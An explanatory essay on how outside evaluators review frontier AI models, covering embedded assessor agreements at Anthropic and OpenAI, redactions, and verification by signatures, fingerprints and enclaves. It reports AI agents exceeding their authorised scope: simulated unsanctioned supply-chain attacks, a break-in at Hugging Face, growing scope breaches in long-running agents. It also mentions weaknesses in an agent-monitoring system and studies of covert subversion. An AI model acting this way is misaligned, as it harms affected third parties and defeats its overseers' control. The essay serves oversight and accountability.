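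Another warning sign is when a developer names a tester but the findings never appear, as with AISI and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the example, an honest developer would always publish the result, while a selective one would omit it for 54% of its models. The tester's name alone shouldn't reassure anyone, though a developer can have innocent reasons for omitting a result, such as security or a test that finished late.

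AISI's finding should raise confidence in OpenAI's reporting and lower confidence in Astra's behaviour, since a dangerous result is still dangerous when it is reported honestly. People can easily confuse these two changes when they praise a company for being open.

### What a reader can look up

A release usually comes with several documents, and the most widely read one may be the least complete. OpenAI printed AISI's findings in the system card but left them out of the seven-point safety overview it published the same day. In the overview, OpenAI wrote that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and named no outside tester. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticised the launch announcement for a similar omission. Socket sells security products, so it has an interest in drawing attention to such attacks,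 but anyone can confirm the omission by comparing the overview with the card.

The tester's own publications can include findings that are missing from the developer's summary. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. The Next Web put the rates at 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's blocking systems for cyberattacks switched off. OpenAI's summary of AISI's work in the system card included no such comparison, which would have complicated the claim that Astra was better at respecting limits.

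This doesn't show that OpenAI suppressed the comparison. AISI was still running follow-up experiments at launch and may not yet have had the figures for earlier models. Astra may also have been better on average across OpenAI's many tests but worse in this setting. But people who decided on 3 September whether to trust the model had only OpenAI's account of how it compared with earlier models.

A reader may have to search for the outside tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists AISI, Apollo and Andon Labs separately in the alignment part of its contents, while the card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on external testing in its introduction. The same few details are worth looking for wherever the tests appear: which version the tester had, for how long, whether it could see the model's reasoning, and how much it thought its results showed.

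Like Google's model cards, OpenAI's system cards can change after publication. OpenAI keeps a dated list of changes at the top of the Astra card, which makes them easier to follow. On 9 September it expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, so later readers see more caution than the first ones did. It explained that a lack of observed failures didn't establish that the model was reliable in other settings. It also removed a chart from another section, saying this would reduce confusion.

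The product can also change. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", agents that run continuously, have their own cloud computer and can act without a new request each time. They use Astra, and OpenAI ran additional tests for them with internal and external teams. One test gave dots a series of related tasks with different permissions. When OpenAI raised the number of intervening tasks from five to ten, the share of samples with moderate breaches of scope rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. Apollo's three days with a near-final version of Astra couldn't have covered a product that works this way for weeks, even though the underlying model has the same name.

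## Do the assessors placed inside laboratories in 2026 have enough access and freedom to speak?

Apollo's three days with Astra were too short to follow a model through training or to see how OpenAI's own staff used it. On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators in for longer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the pace of AI progress, and the first step of his plan was to bring evaluators into the laboratories, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the commitment as "stronger independent, third-party assessment" of its models and safety practices. Altman said evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety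 program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

Employees can read colleagues' messages, ask questions over lunch and come across problems that nobody planned to show them, but they can't normally publish what they find. A useful assessor needs an employee's access and an outsider's freedom to speak. An assessor with access alone would inform only the company, while one who speaks freely about hand-picked evidence may unknowingly draw the wrong conclusions.

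### Two exercises at OpenAI in the summer

OpenAI had already let outsiders in twice before Altman made his promise. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it allowed researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to examine its internal records, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, reported that the team had three members. They had two days on site at first, and two further invitations brought the total to six days.

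The three assessors had at most 18 working days on site between them, and far more material than they could read. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents often produced output that was wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

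The investigation was still valuable. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators, credited METR with revealing the scale of the incident. The investigators also knew that something had gone wrong and roughly where to look, which someone reviewing a release usually doesn't. Their findings about what the agents did are therefore more reliable than any impression that nothing else happened, since an AI agent that misses a key detail leaves no trace of the omission for a human to correct.

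The other exercise was a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. CNA reported that the two researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site and they worked on company devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed all those affecting the safeguards it had in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

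OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators, METR and Redwood, could not independently disclose what it had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future. However, UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that the pilot's purpose was to try out deep access, and that METR and Redwood never meant it to give the public a full picture of the monitoring system.

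### Why it matters whether readers know about redactions

A redaction that readers know about does much less damage than a secret one. Suppose assessors carry out 100 assessments and find a serious problem in 40. The developer redacts the problem as confidential in 20 of those 40 reports, and redacts something harmless from 30 of the other 60.

If the assessors can't mention redactions, the public sees 80 reports that describe no serious problem, and 60 of them are accurate. A reader of one of these reports can be 75% confident that the assessors found nothing serious. If the assessors mark every redaction, 30 of the 80 reports are unmarked, and a reader can trust all of these. For 30 of the 50 marked reports, the assessors found nothing serious, so a reader of a marked report should be 60% confident that they found nothing serious.

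An assessor helps readers even more if it can also say whether a redaction affected its conclusions, because they can then tell harmless redactions from serious ones. METR did this in the spring of 2026, when it studied the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the top that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

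METR's freedom to write about OpenAI varied a good deal within one year. In June, between the spring report and the summer pilot, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader who knows only that METR examined OpenAI can't tell which terms applied.

### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

About three weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, and warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

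Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that, according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

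OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduced the statement, in which OpenAI also claimed to have found a breach of trust that went beyond anything in the letter. OpenAI insisted that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and said that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that the three researchers had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI said that the misconduct went further, but didn't publicly say what else it involved.

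Both sides connect the dismissals with what the researchers told outside safety organisations. They disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule, and about whether OpenAI would have fired them for it if they had been less critical. The two sides have not published enough for outsiders to settle either question. Korbak's account of his exit meeting is first-hand, but his explanation of OpenAI's motive is an inference. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep a personnel matter private, but it is asking the public to accept the result of an investigation without saying who carried it out or what the researchers did. A vague claim that a model passed safety review presents much the same difficulty.

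The dismissals could make assessors' work harder even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An employee who hears that a colleague was fired over conversations with METR, but doesn't know which ones, may say as little as possible to any assessor. Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the affair as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR was among the four organisations that OpenAI chose in November.

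### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic announced its arrangement first, on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The METR employees do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

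METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what the passage contained. In return, METR accepted binding confidentiality agreements and agreed to keep the embedded team's work from its other staff, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

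These terms came out of a negotiation. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October, the day before the announcement, METR published a proposal that called for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

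METR is so far the only organisation with this much freedom at Anthropic, which is creating three tiers of evaluator and has placed only METR in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after that review.

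Anthropic also names Accenture, the consulting company, as an evaluator. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reported that Anthropic and Accenture had each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, whereas METR takes no money from AI developers. Anthropic's own criteria for an evaluator include financial and operational independence from the company it evaluates. Accenture is big enough that it may not depend on Anthropic, but a joint investment of this size gives it a reason to want the safeguards to look good.

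So "Anthropic's independent evaluators" could refer to METR, which can publish criticism over the company's objections, or to SecureBio, which can't publish without permission.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. The table draws on the terms, which thezvi quoted at length, and on reporting by Boise State Public Radio and Mother Jones. In a company attestation, OpenAI formally states that a claim is true when an assessor could not establish it alone.

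| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by analysing the model's internals |
| Duration | Four months, with six people | One training run in the first phase | Six weeks, and about eight more planned for early 2027 | During training runs |
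| Staff access | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | OpenAI's description lists checkpoints and records, not staff | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Goodfire's researchers work inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
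| Company attestation | Needed for anything learned from employees that Apollo can't establish independently | Available through a general procedure | Available through a general procedure | Available through a general procedure |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | Findings, after redaction, but none on models used only inside OpenAI | Findings as the work goes on, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

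Apollo has the most detailed published terms. If all six of its people work full time, they will spend about 500 working days at OpenAI, compared with the 18 or fewer that the Hugging Face investigators spent on site. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. For the first question, Apollo will receive code, datasets, and results from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The results will include the model's reasoning and rewards where available, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator would need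 records like these to check OpenAI's hedged statements about how training had affected Astra's reasoning.

Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold or redact anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is valuable but may be hard to enforce, because the most damaging evidence about a model will often contain details of how OpenAI trained it, and OpenAI could have a legitimate reason to redact evidence that it also benefits from hiding.

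The main protection against this is that Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency" and considers them an essential part of the pilot. In the example of the 100 assessments, these explanations would let readers know which reports to distrust, instead of having 75% confidence in every clean one. The right to explain redactions is a clear improvement on the summer pilot, whose evaluators could not disclose them at all.

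Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that the company ignored a warning from one of its monitors. Under the rule on attestations, Apollo can look for the warning in the records it has. If it finds proof, it can publish the finding, subject to redaction. If it can't find proof, it can ask OpenAI to attest that the employee was right. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

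This gives OpenAI reasonable protection, since Apollo can't publish office gossip as fact. It also helps readers, because an error in a formal statement carries more risk than one in a casual remark, and if OpenAI visibly refuses to make a statement, readers may judge it harshly, as Grossman's buyers judge a silent seller. But the process could expose the employee who spoke to Apollo. To ask for an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI roughly what it heard, and if only a few people knew about the warning, the company may be able to work out who talked. After the October dismissals, some employees will probably consider that risk before saying anything.

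METR's agreement is considerably narrower. Within the chosen run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company, giving the Hugging Face breach as an example. In its October proposal, METR wrote that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI and METR have agreed only preliminarily on a second, broader assessment of monitoring.

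### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Many AI safety researchers think the assessors don't have enough access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that their access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees. Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee who isn't on an approved list. None of the assessors can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service. Von Arx compared their position to being an "employee" with no Slack and only approved colleagues to talk to.

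The three dismissed researchers made similar criticisms, arguing that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. Balesni wrote that during his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised much more, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the September promise "just an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. The researchers' dispute with OpenAI is a reason to treat their accounts with some caution, but anyone can compare the published terms with Altman's words.

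OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for checking its safety claims. OpenAI also linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it signed in September. thezvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's own, stronger promise.

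The concern about secrets is reasonable, because METR works with several competing developers and an assessor might later take a job at one of them. Reuters reported that AI companies worry about this. Narrow questions also have an advantage. Six people with permission to look at everything might cover a lot of it badly, while readers will be able to see whether Apollo answered each of its four questions.

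But approved lists make it harder for assessors to find problems that nobody thought to ask about. Tasha McCauley heard about the unreviewed GPT-4 test in India only by chance. An assessor who can't read Slack, and who has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on the list, is much less likely to hear about such a test.

thezvi raised the objection that matters most for review claims: none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo may discover whether a model tries to escape monitoring, and METR may find misbehaviour that OpenAI overlooked. Neither job includes finding out whether the Safety Advisory Group saw the results before a release, or whether the board's committee approved it. Transluce may come closest in early 2027, because its planned second assessment includes information on how test results influence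 release decisions. On the published terms, though, an outsider who wanted to verify a sentence like "our safety committee reviewed this model" would get little help from any of the four.

OpenAI's agreements therefore give assessors less than what is ordinarily meant by employee-like access, but much more than a few days with a near-final model. Nathan Calvin called METR's scope extremely narrow but still considered the collaborations reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step. The second phase should show whether it does. Wider access for METR, or permission to examine incidents, would be better evidence than another statement of intent.

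### The same evaluator in two companies

METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI but on different terms, and its competence can't explain the difference. At Anthropic it can examine risks, incidents and the company's practices, while at OpenAI it begins with a single training run. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR, but OpenAI's description of METR's access doesn't mention conversations with staff. Anthropic limited redactions to a few categories in advance, whereas OpenAI reserves the right to remove confidential information, which could cover more. METR should also need fewer attestations from Anthropic because it has access to the systems themselves.

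The comparison is less one-sided for other evaluators. Apollo can publish unfavourable conclusions about OpenAI and explain what the company removed. SecureBio, in Anthropic's lowest tier, needs approval to publish anything. A biological risk specialist that wanted to speak freely might do better with Apollo's terms at OpenAI than with SecureBio's at Anthropic.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners permanently inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank can't decline to renew its examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic by an agreement that presumably either side could end. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure,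 while six people at an AI laboratory would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell sells security services and wasn't describing anything he had seen at Anthropic. But the three Hugging Face investigators had the same problem with a single incident, and had to rely on AI agents they didn't fully trust.

More people wouldn't give METR access to what Anthropic keeps off limits. Because that includes model architecture, METR may have to rely on the developer's assurance about how much reasoning Claude can do silently, as it did with GPT-5. Anthropic fears that evaluators who also work with competitors could leak architectural details, though Clubic reported that Anthropic generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. If Anthropic refuses a request, METR can tell readers that it couldn't check. Readers would then have to take Anthropic's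 word for whether METR had seen the reasoning that mattered.

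## Can a claim of review be checked without trusting the developer?

When Anthropic keeps METR away from part of its systems, METR can at least tell readers. Readers of most review claims have no such help and need some other way to check. A sentence like "METR reviewed this model before release and judged the risk low" contains four claims:

1. A review took place.
2. It covered the model that customers now use.
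3. The reviewer reached the stated conclusion.
4. The reviewer did the work competently.

Any of these four claims can be false while the others are true. Apollo reviewed an early version of Claude Opus 4 and reached a conclusion, but customers never used that version. The Deployment Safety Board ruled on one GPT-4 enhancement, but by Toner's account it had not approved the other two that Altman said it had. The claims also need different kinds of proof.

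### Statements in the reviewer's own name

If the reviewer publishes its own dated statement, readers can check whether the review took place and what it concluded without relying on the developer's summary.

A digital signature costs almost nothing and makes the statement harder to forge or alter. The reviewer has two linked numbers, called keys, and keeps one secret and publishes the other. Software combines the secret key with the text to produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. If someone later changes "moderate risk" to "low risk", the check fails.

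The statement also has to include enough detail. The Canadian government guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, recommends that evaluators disclose enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it.

A signature proves who made a statement, but not that the signer was free to say something else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that rely on non-public information. A developer with a veto over publication could allow only favourable statements to appear, all of them genuine.

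Developers also paraphrase reviews, and a standing right to correct the developer would help with this. It would let the reviewer publicly contradict the developer's account of the review at any time, without asking permission. Suppose developers overstate the review in 20 of every 100 announcements. If reviewers can't respond, a reader can be 80% confident in any one announcement. If reviewers can respond and they correct 15 of the 20, then 80 of the 85 uncorrected announcements are accurate, and a reader can be 94% confident in those. But a reviewer that fears losing access may keep quiet. If reviewers correct only five, a reader can be 84% confident in an uncorrected announcement.

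Reviewers make mistakes, so developers need some protection too. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors without letting them unduly influence the conclusions.

### A fingerprint for the model

Even a signed statement can leave the model's identity unclear, because a developer may keep a product's name while changing the files behind it. A cryptographic hash can identify the files. It works like this:

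1. The reviewer takes the files that contain the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. It adds the configuration, such as the safeguards and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model.
2. The reviewer runs a public formula such as SHA-256 over the files. The result is a string of 64 characters, the hash or fingerprint. The same files always give the same string, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, for example, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.
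3. The reviewer puts the fingerprint in its signed statement. This doesn't expose the model, because nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the files, or to build different files with the same string.
4. After the release, someone with access to the deployed files computes their fingerprint and compares the two.

The mathematics behind a fingerprint of a model's weights is very reliable, so the main weakness is who computes it. An evaluator that only queries the model over the internet never holds the weights and has to accept whatever fingerprint the developer supplies. An assessor embedded at the developer might compute the fingerprint directly, but would still need to know that the fingerprinted files were the ones it had tested.

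The final comparison is easy for a model like gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. Users of a hosted model such as Astra can't make this comparison because they receive only its answers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, a 2026 paper on detecting swapped models, describes outside auditors as usually limited to the same fixed interface as customers.

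A model's answers may not reveal that it has been swapped for another. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, using open models so that they had copies to compare against. They trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of a compressed, cheaper version of the same model, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, which is chance level. A statistical comparison of many answers did better on large models, but it also fell to chance level when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version.

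Cai and colleagues switched off the randomness in two models and sent 100 questions to several providers. Even honest providers' outputs never exactly matched those of the researchers' own copies. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each word works better, but the auditor needs the weights. *API-TAIL* (2026), a newer method, works from the text of the answers but also requires the weights. It has to allow for honest providers' undocumented system prompts and settings, which can look like a swapped model.

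### When a match or a mismatch misleads

Fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its weights and therefore its fingerprint, whether the change fixed a spelling habit or removed the model's refusals. A mismatch means the weights changed, but a reader can't tell from it whether the change matters.

Changes outside the weights cause the opposite problem. If the reviewer fingerprinted only the weights, the developer could rewrite the system prompt or switch off a blocking system and the fingerprints would still match. For example, Astra misbehaved far less often in AISI's simulated hacking tasks once its instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, but a fingerprint of the weights couldn't detect that change.

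The remedy is to fingerprint the configuration as well. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure has a confidential AI service that does something similar, publishing a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. But every routine edit then breaks the match. Brundage and colleagues suggested that audit findings should state the conditions under which they hold and lapse when those conditions fail. A reviewer could list in advance which changes would void its conclusion, so that correcting a typo in the prompt wouldn't require a new review.

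### Hardware attestation

Someone still has to compare the deployed files with the reviewed ones. For a hosted model, that person is normally an employee of the developer. With hardware attestation, a processor does this job instead. Some chips can run a program in an enclave, an area of memory that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The chip measures the software loaded into the enclave and signs the measurement with a key that the operator can't extract. An outsider who trusts the chip's manufacturer can check the signature and learn which program is running.

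Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a review procedure on this in three steps:

1. If the model is too big for the enclave, the enclave compresses it and signs a record linking the fingerprints of the original and the compressed version.
2. The developer loads the encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted test code and questions. Neither sees the other's material, so the developer can't train on the questions and the auditor can't copy the model. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record in a public log, linking the fingerprints of the model, code and questions to the score.
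3. Another enclave serves the model to customers. It stops if the model's fingerprint doesn't match the log. With each answer, the customer receives a signed record linking the answer to the audited model and its score.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model running on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs such models. An audit of the compressed model may therefore not apply to the full one, even if the enclave proves where the audit came from.

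The prototype was slow and expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. Using an ordinary processor without an enclave raised the cost about 22 times, to $2.61, and adding the enclave slightly more than doubled that.

Newer GPUs can work as part of an enclave, and the performance loss is now much smaller. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of under 3% in total output on one GPU handling 64 requests at once. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a model with 229 billion parameters and lost about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. With poorly configured software, the loss was 30 to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor. They assumed that the enclave was secure and did not measure how much attestation slows the system.

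Other researchers were recently more pessimistic. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes running whole pipelines in enclaves as impractical for large models, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) names the lack of multi-GPU support as the central limitation. The eight-GPU results largely answer the second objection for a single machine, but a leading model may need several machines, which Asad and Grunseid did not test.

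Speed therefore no longer seems the main obstacle. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that none let customers verify through its ordinary interface that a model was running in an enclave. Three of the four offer tools for evaluating models, but none of those tools signs the results. Ansari attributed the lack of attested models to the companies' product decisions, not to missing technology, and thought they could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years.

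Enclaves still require trust in the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which one to trust. But each additional system adds another place where the weights could leak. Someone also has to read the test code, because a fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show whether it is any good. In Schnabl and colleagues' procedure, the auditor and a regulator agree on the code beforehand.

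### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is mathematical evidence that a computation was done correctly, and it keeps the secret inputs hidden without requiring anyone to trust a chip. A developer can use one to prove that a model with a given fingerprint produced a given answer, without revealing the weights.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to whole evaluations. The developer runs the test, generates a proof for each answer, and publishes the proofs with the score and the fingerprint. A customer who doubts an answer can later challenge the developer to prove that the same model produces it.

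Customers wouldn't have to challenge every answer. If a developer secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of answers, 100 random challenges would have a 99% chance of including at least one. If it did so for 1%, the chance would be 63%. South and colleagues acknowledged a small gap: the proof shows that the reviewed model can produce the answer, not that it originally did.

The proofs are slow to generate. For the largest language model that South and colleagues tested, which had 250,000 parameters, generating one proof took about 46 minutes and checking it took less than three seconds. A language model needs a separate proof for each token it writes, so a test with 500 one-token answers would take about 16 days if the developer generated the proofs one after another, though it could run many at once.

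*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses a separate proof for each layer of the model and links the layers with hashes. Wang projected that a proof for GPT-2-Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, would take about 14 minutes, but had measured only smaller pieces. The model in the eight-GPU enclave test was more than 1,800 times larger than GPT-2-Small. Ansari estimated that zero-knowledge proofs for the largest models were roughly five to ten years away.

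### One review from start to release

Even if a developer and an evaluator agree to use signed statements, fingerprints and enclaves for a new model, someone can still cheat at any step.

| Step | What goes on record | What someone could still fake |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator announces the review | A signed notice with the date, the model's fingerprint and the planned tests | The developer could hide earlier reviews by other evaluators |
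| Both sides load their files into an enclave | Fingerprints of the model and the tests, signed by the chip | The developer could submit a model trained to do well on tests of this kind, and the evaluator could write an easy test |
| The enclave runs the tests | The score, signed by the chip | The chip's maker, or someone who has broken its security, could forge the record |
| The evaluator publishes its conclusion | A signed statement | The evaluator could soften its judgement to keep the contract |
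| The developer releases the model | A record from the serving enclave with the same fingerprint | The developer could send some customers to ordinary servers, or weaken a safeguard that runs outside the enclave |
| The developer announces the result | An announcement that readers can compare with the evaluator's statement | The developer could leave out an important caveat, unless the evaluator is free to correct it |

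Suppose two days before launch, staff notice that the model refuses harmless chemistry questions, and they fine-tune it slightly. Its fingerprint no longer matches the reviewed version's. The developer can release the reviewed version, ask the evaluator to test the new one, or admit that the review covered an earlier version. Without a fingerprint, the developer could have said nothing, and outsiders would probably never have known.

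The records protect customers only if their software checks the record attached to each answer and rejects answers without one. Otherwise the developer could use ordinary servers for most customers at little risk.

### A proven result from the wrong test

These tools can show that a stated test ran on a stated model, but not that it was the right test or that the reviewer was competent. South and colleagues pointed out that a developer could train a model to do well on a particular set of tests and then serve exactly that model. Every proof would be valid even if the model were bad.

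Similarly, an enclave would have put Apollo's low figures for Astra's misbehaviour beyond dispute. But Apollo would still have had its reasons for discounting them, because the testing period was short and the model was aware of being tested.

Much of a good review also can't be written as a fixed program. Andrew White used his knowledge of chemistry to get GPT-4 to suggest a nerve agent, and METR's investigators pieced together the Hugging Face breach from internal records. An enclave could record which model White used, but not whether he asked the right questions. Other experts have to judge that, and they can do so only if the reviewer explains its methods. Brundage and colleagues think it is not yet technically or organisationally feasible for an audit to rule out serious deception by the company.

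### Would signed statements be enough?

The practical objection to these verification methods is that signed statements would settle most present doubts with far less effort. The known cases support this. A dated statement from OpenAI's safety committee would have shown whether it reviewed o1 before the release and what it concluded. A statement from the UK AI Security Institute would have shown that it received Gemini 2.5 Pro after the public did. If the Deployment Safety Board had sent its decisions directly to OpenAI's directors, they would have known which GPT-4 enhancements it had approved. None of these cases raised the question of whether a developer had secretly swapped one model for another.

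Outsiders have had almost no way to detect whether a developer swapped the reviewed model for another, so the lack of known swaps is weaker evidence than it seems. South and colleagues imagine an AI version of the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which a company fine-tunes a model for safety, publishes its results, and then serves customers the version without the fine-tuning because it performs better. An honest evaluator's signed statement wouldn't expose this, because it would be true of the model the evaluator saw.

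Even so, signed statements should come first. They address the failures seen so far, and an evaluator that holds the weights can add a fingerprint of them with almost no extra work. Enclaves are most worthwhile for models whose safeguards prevent very serious harm, because an undisclosed change after the review could be dangerous. Zero-knowledge proofs are still too slow for any model that needs such review.

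Signed statements are easy to produce, but developers may not want to allow them. An evaluator whose contract requires OpenAI's written approval for publication could sign a statement but couldn't show it to anyone without that approval.

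## Who should choose, pay and supervise the reviewers?

Evaluators accept terms like these because the developer decides whom to let in. Other industries have much the same problem. The company under review usually picks and pays its reviewer, so a reviewer who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Most research on this conflict of interest used to be theoretical, but in one Indian state economists and a regulator changed the arrangement for about half of a group of factories and compared the results.

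### The Gujarat experiment

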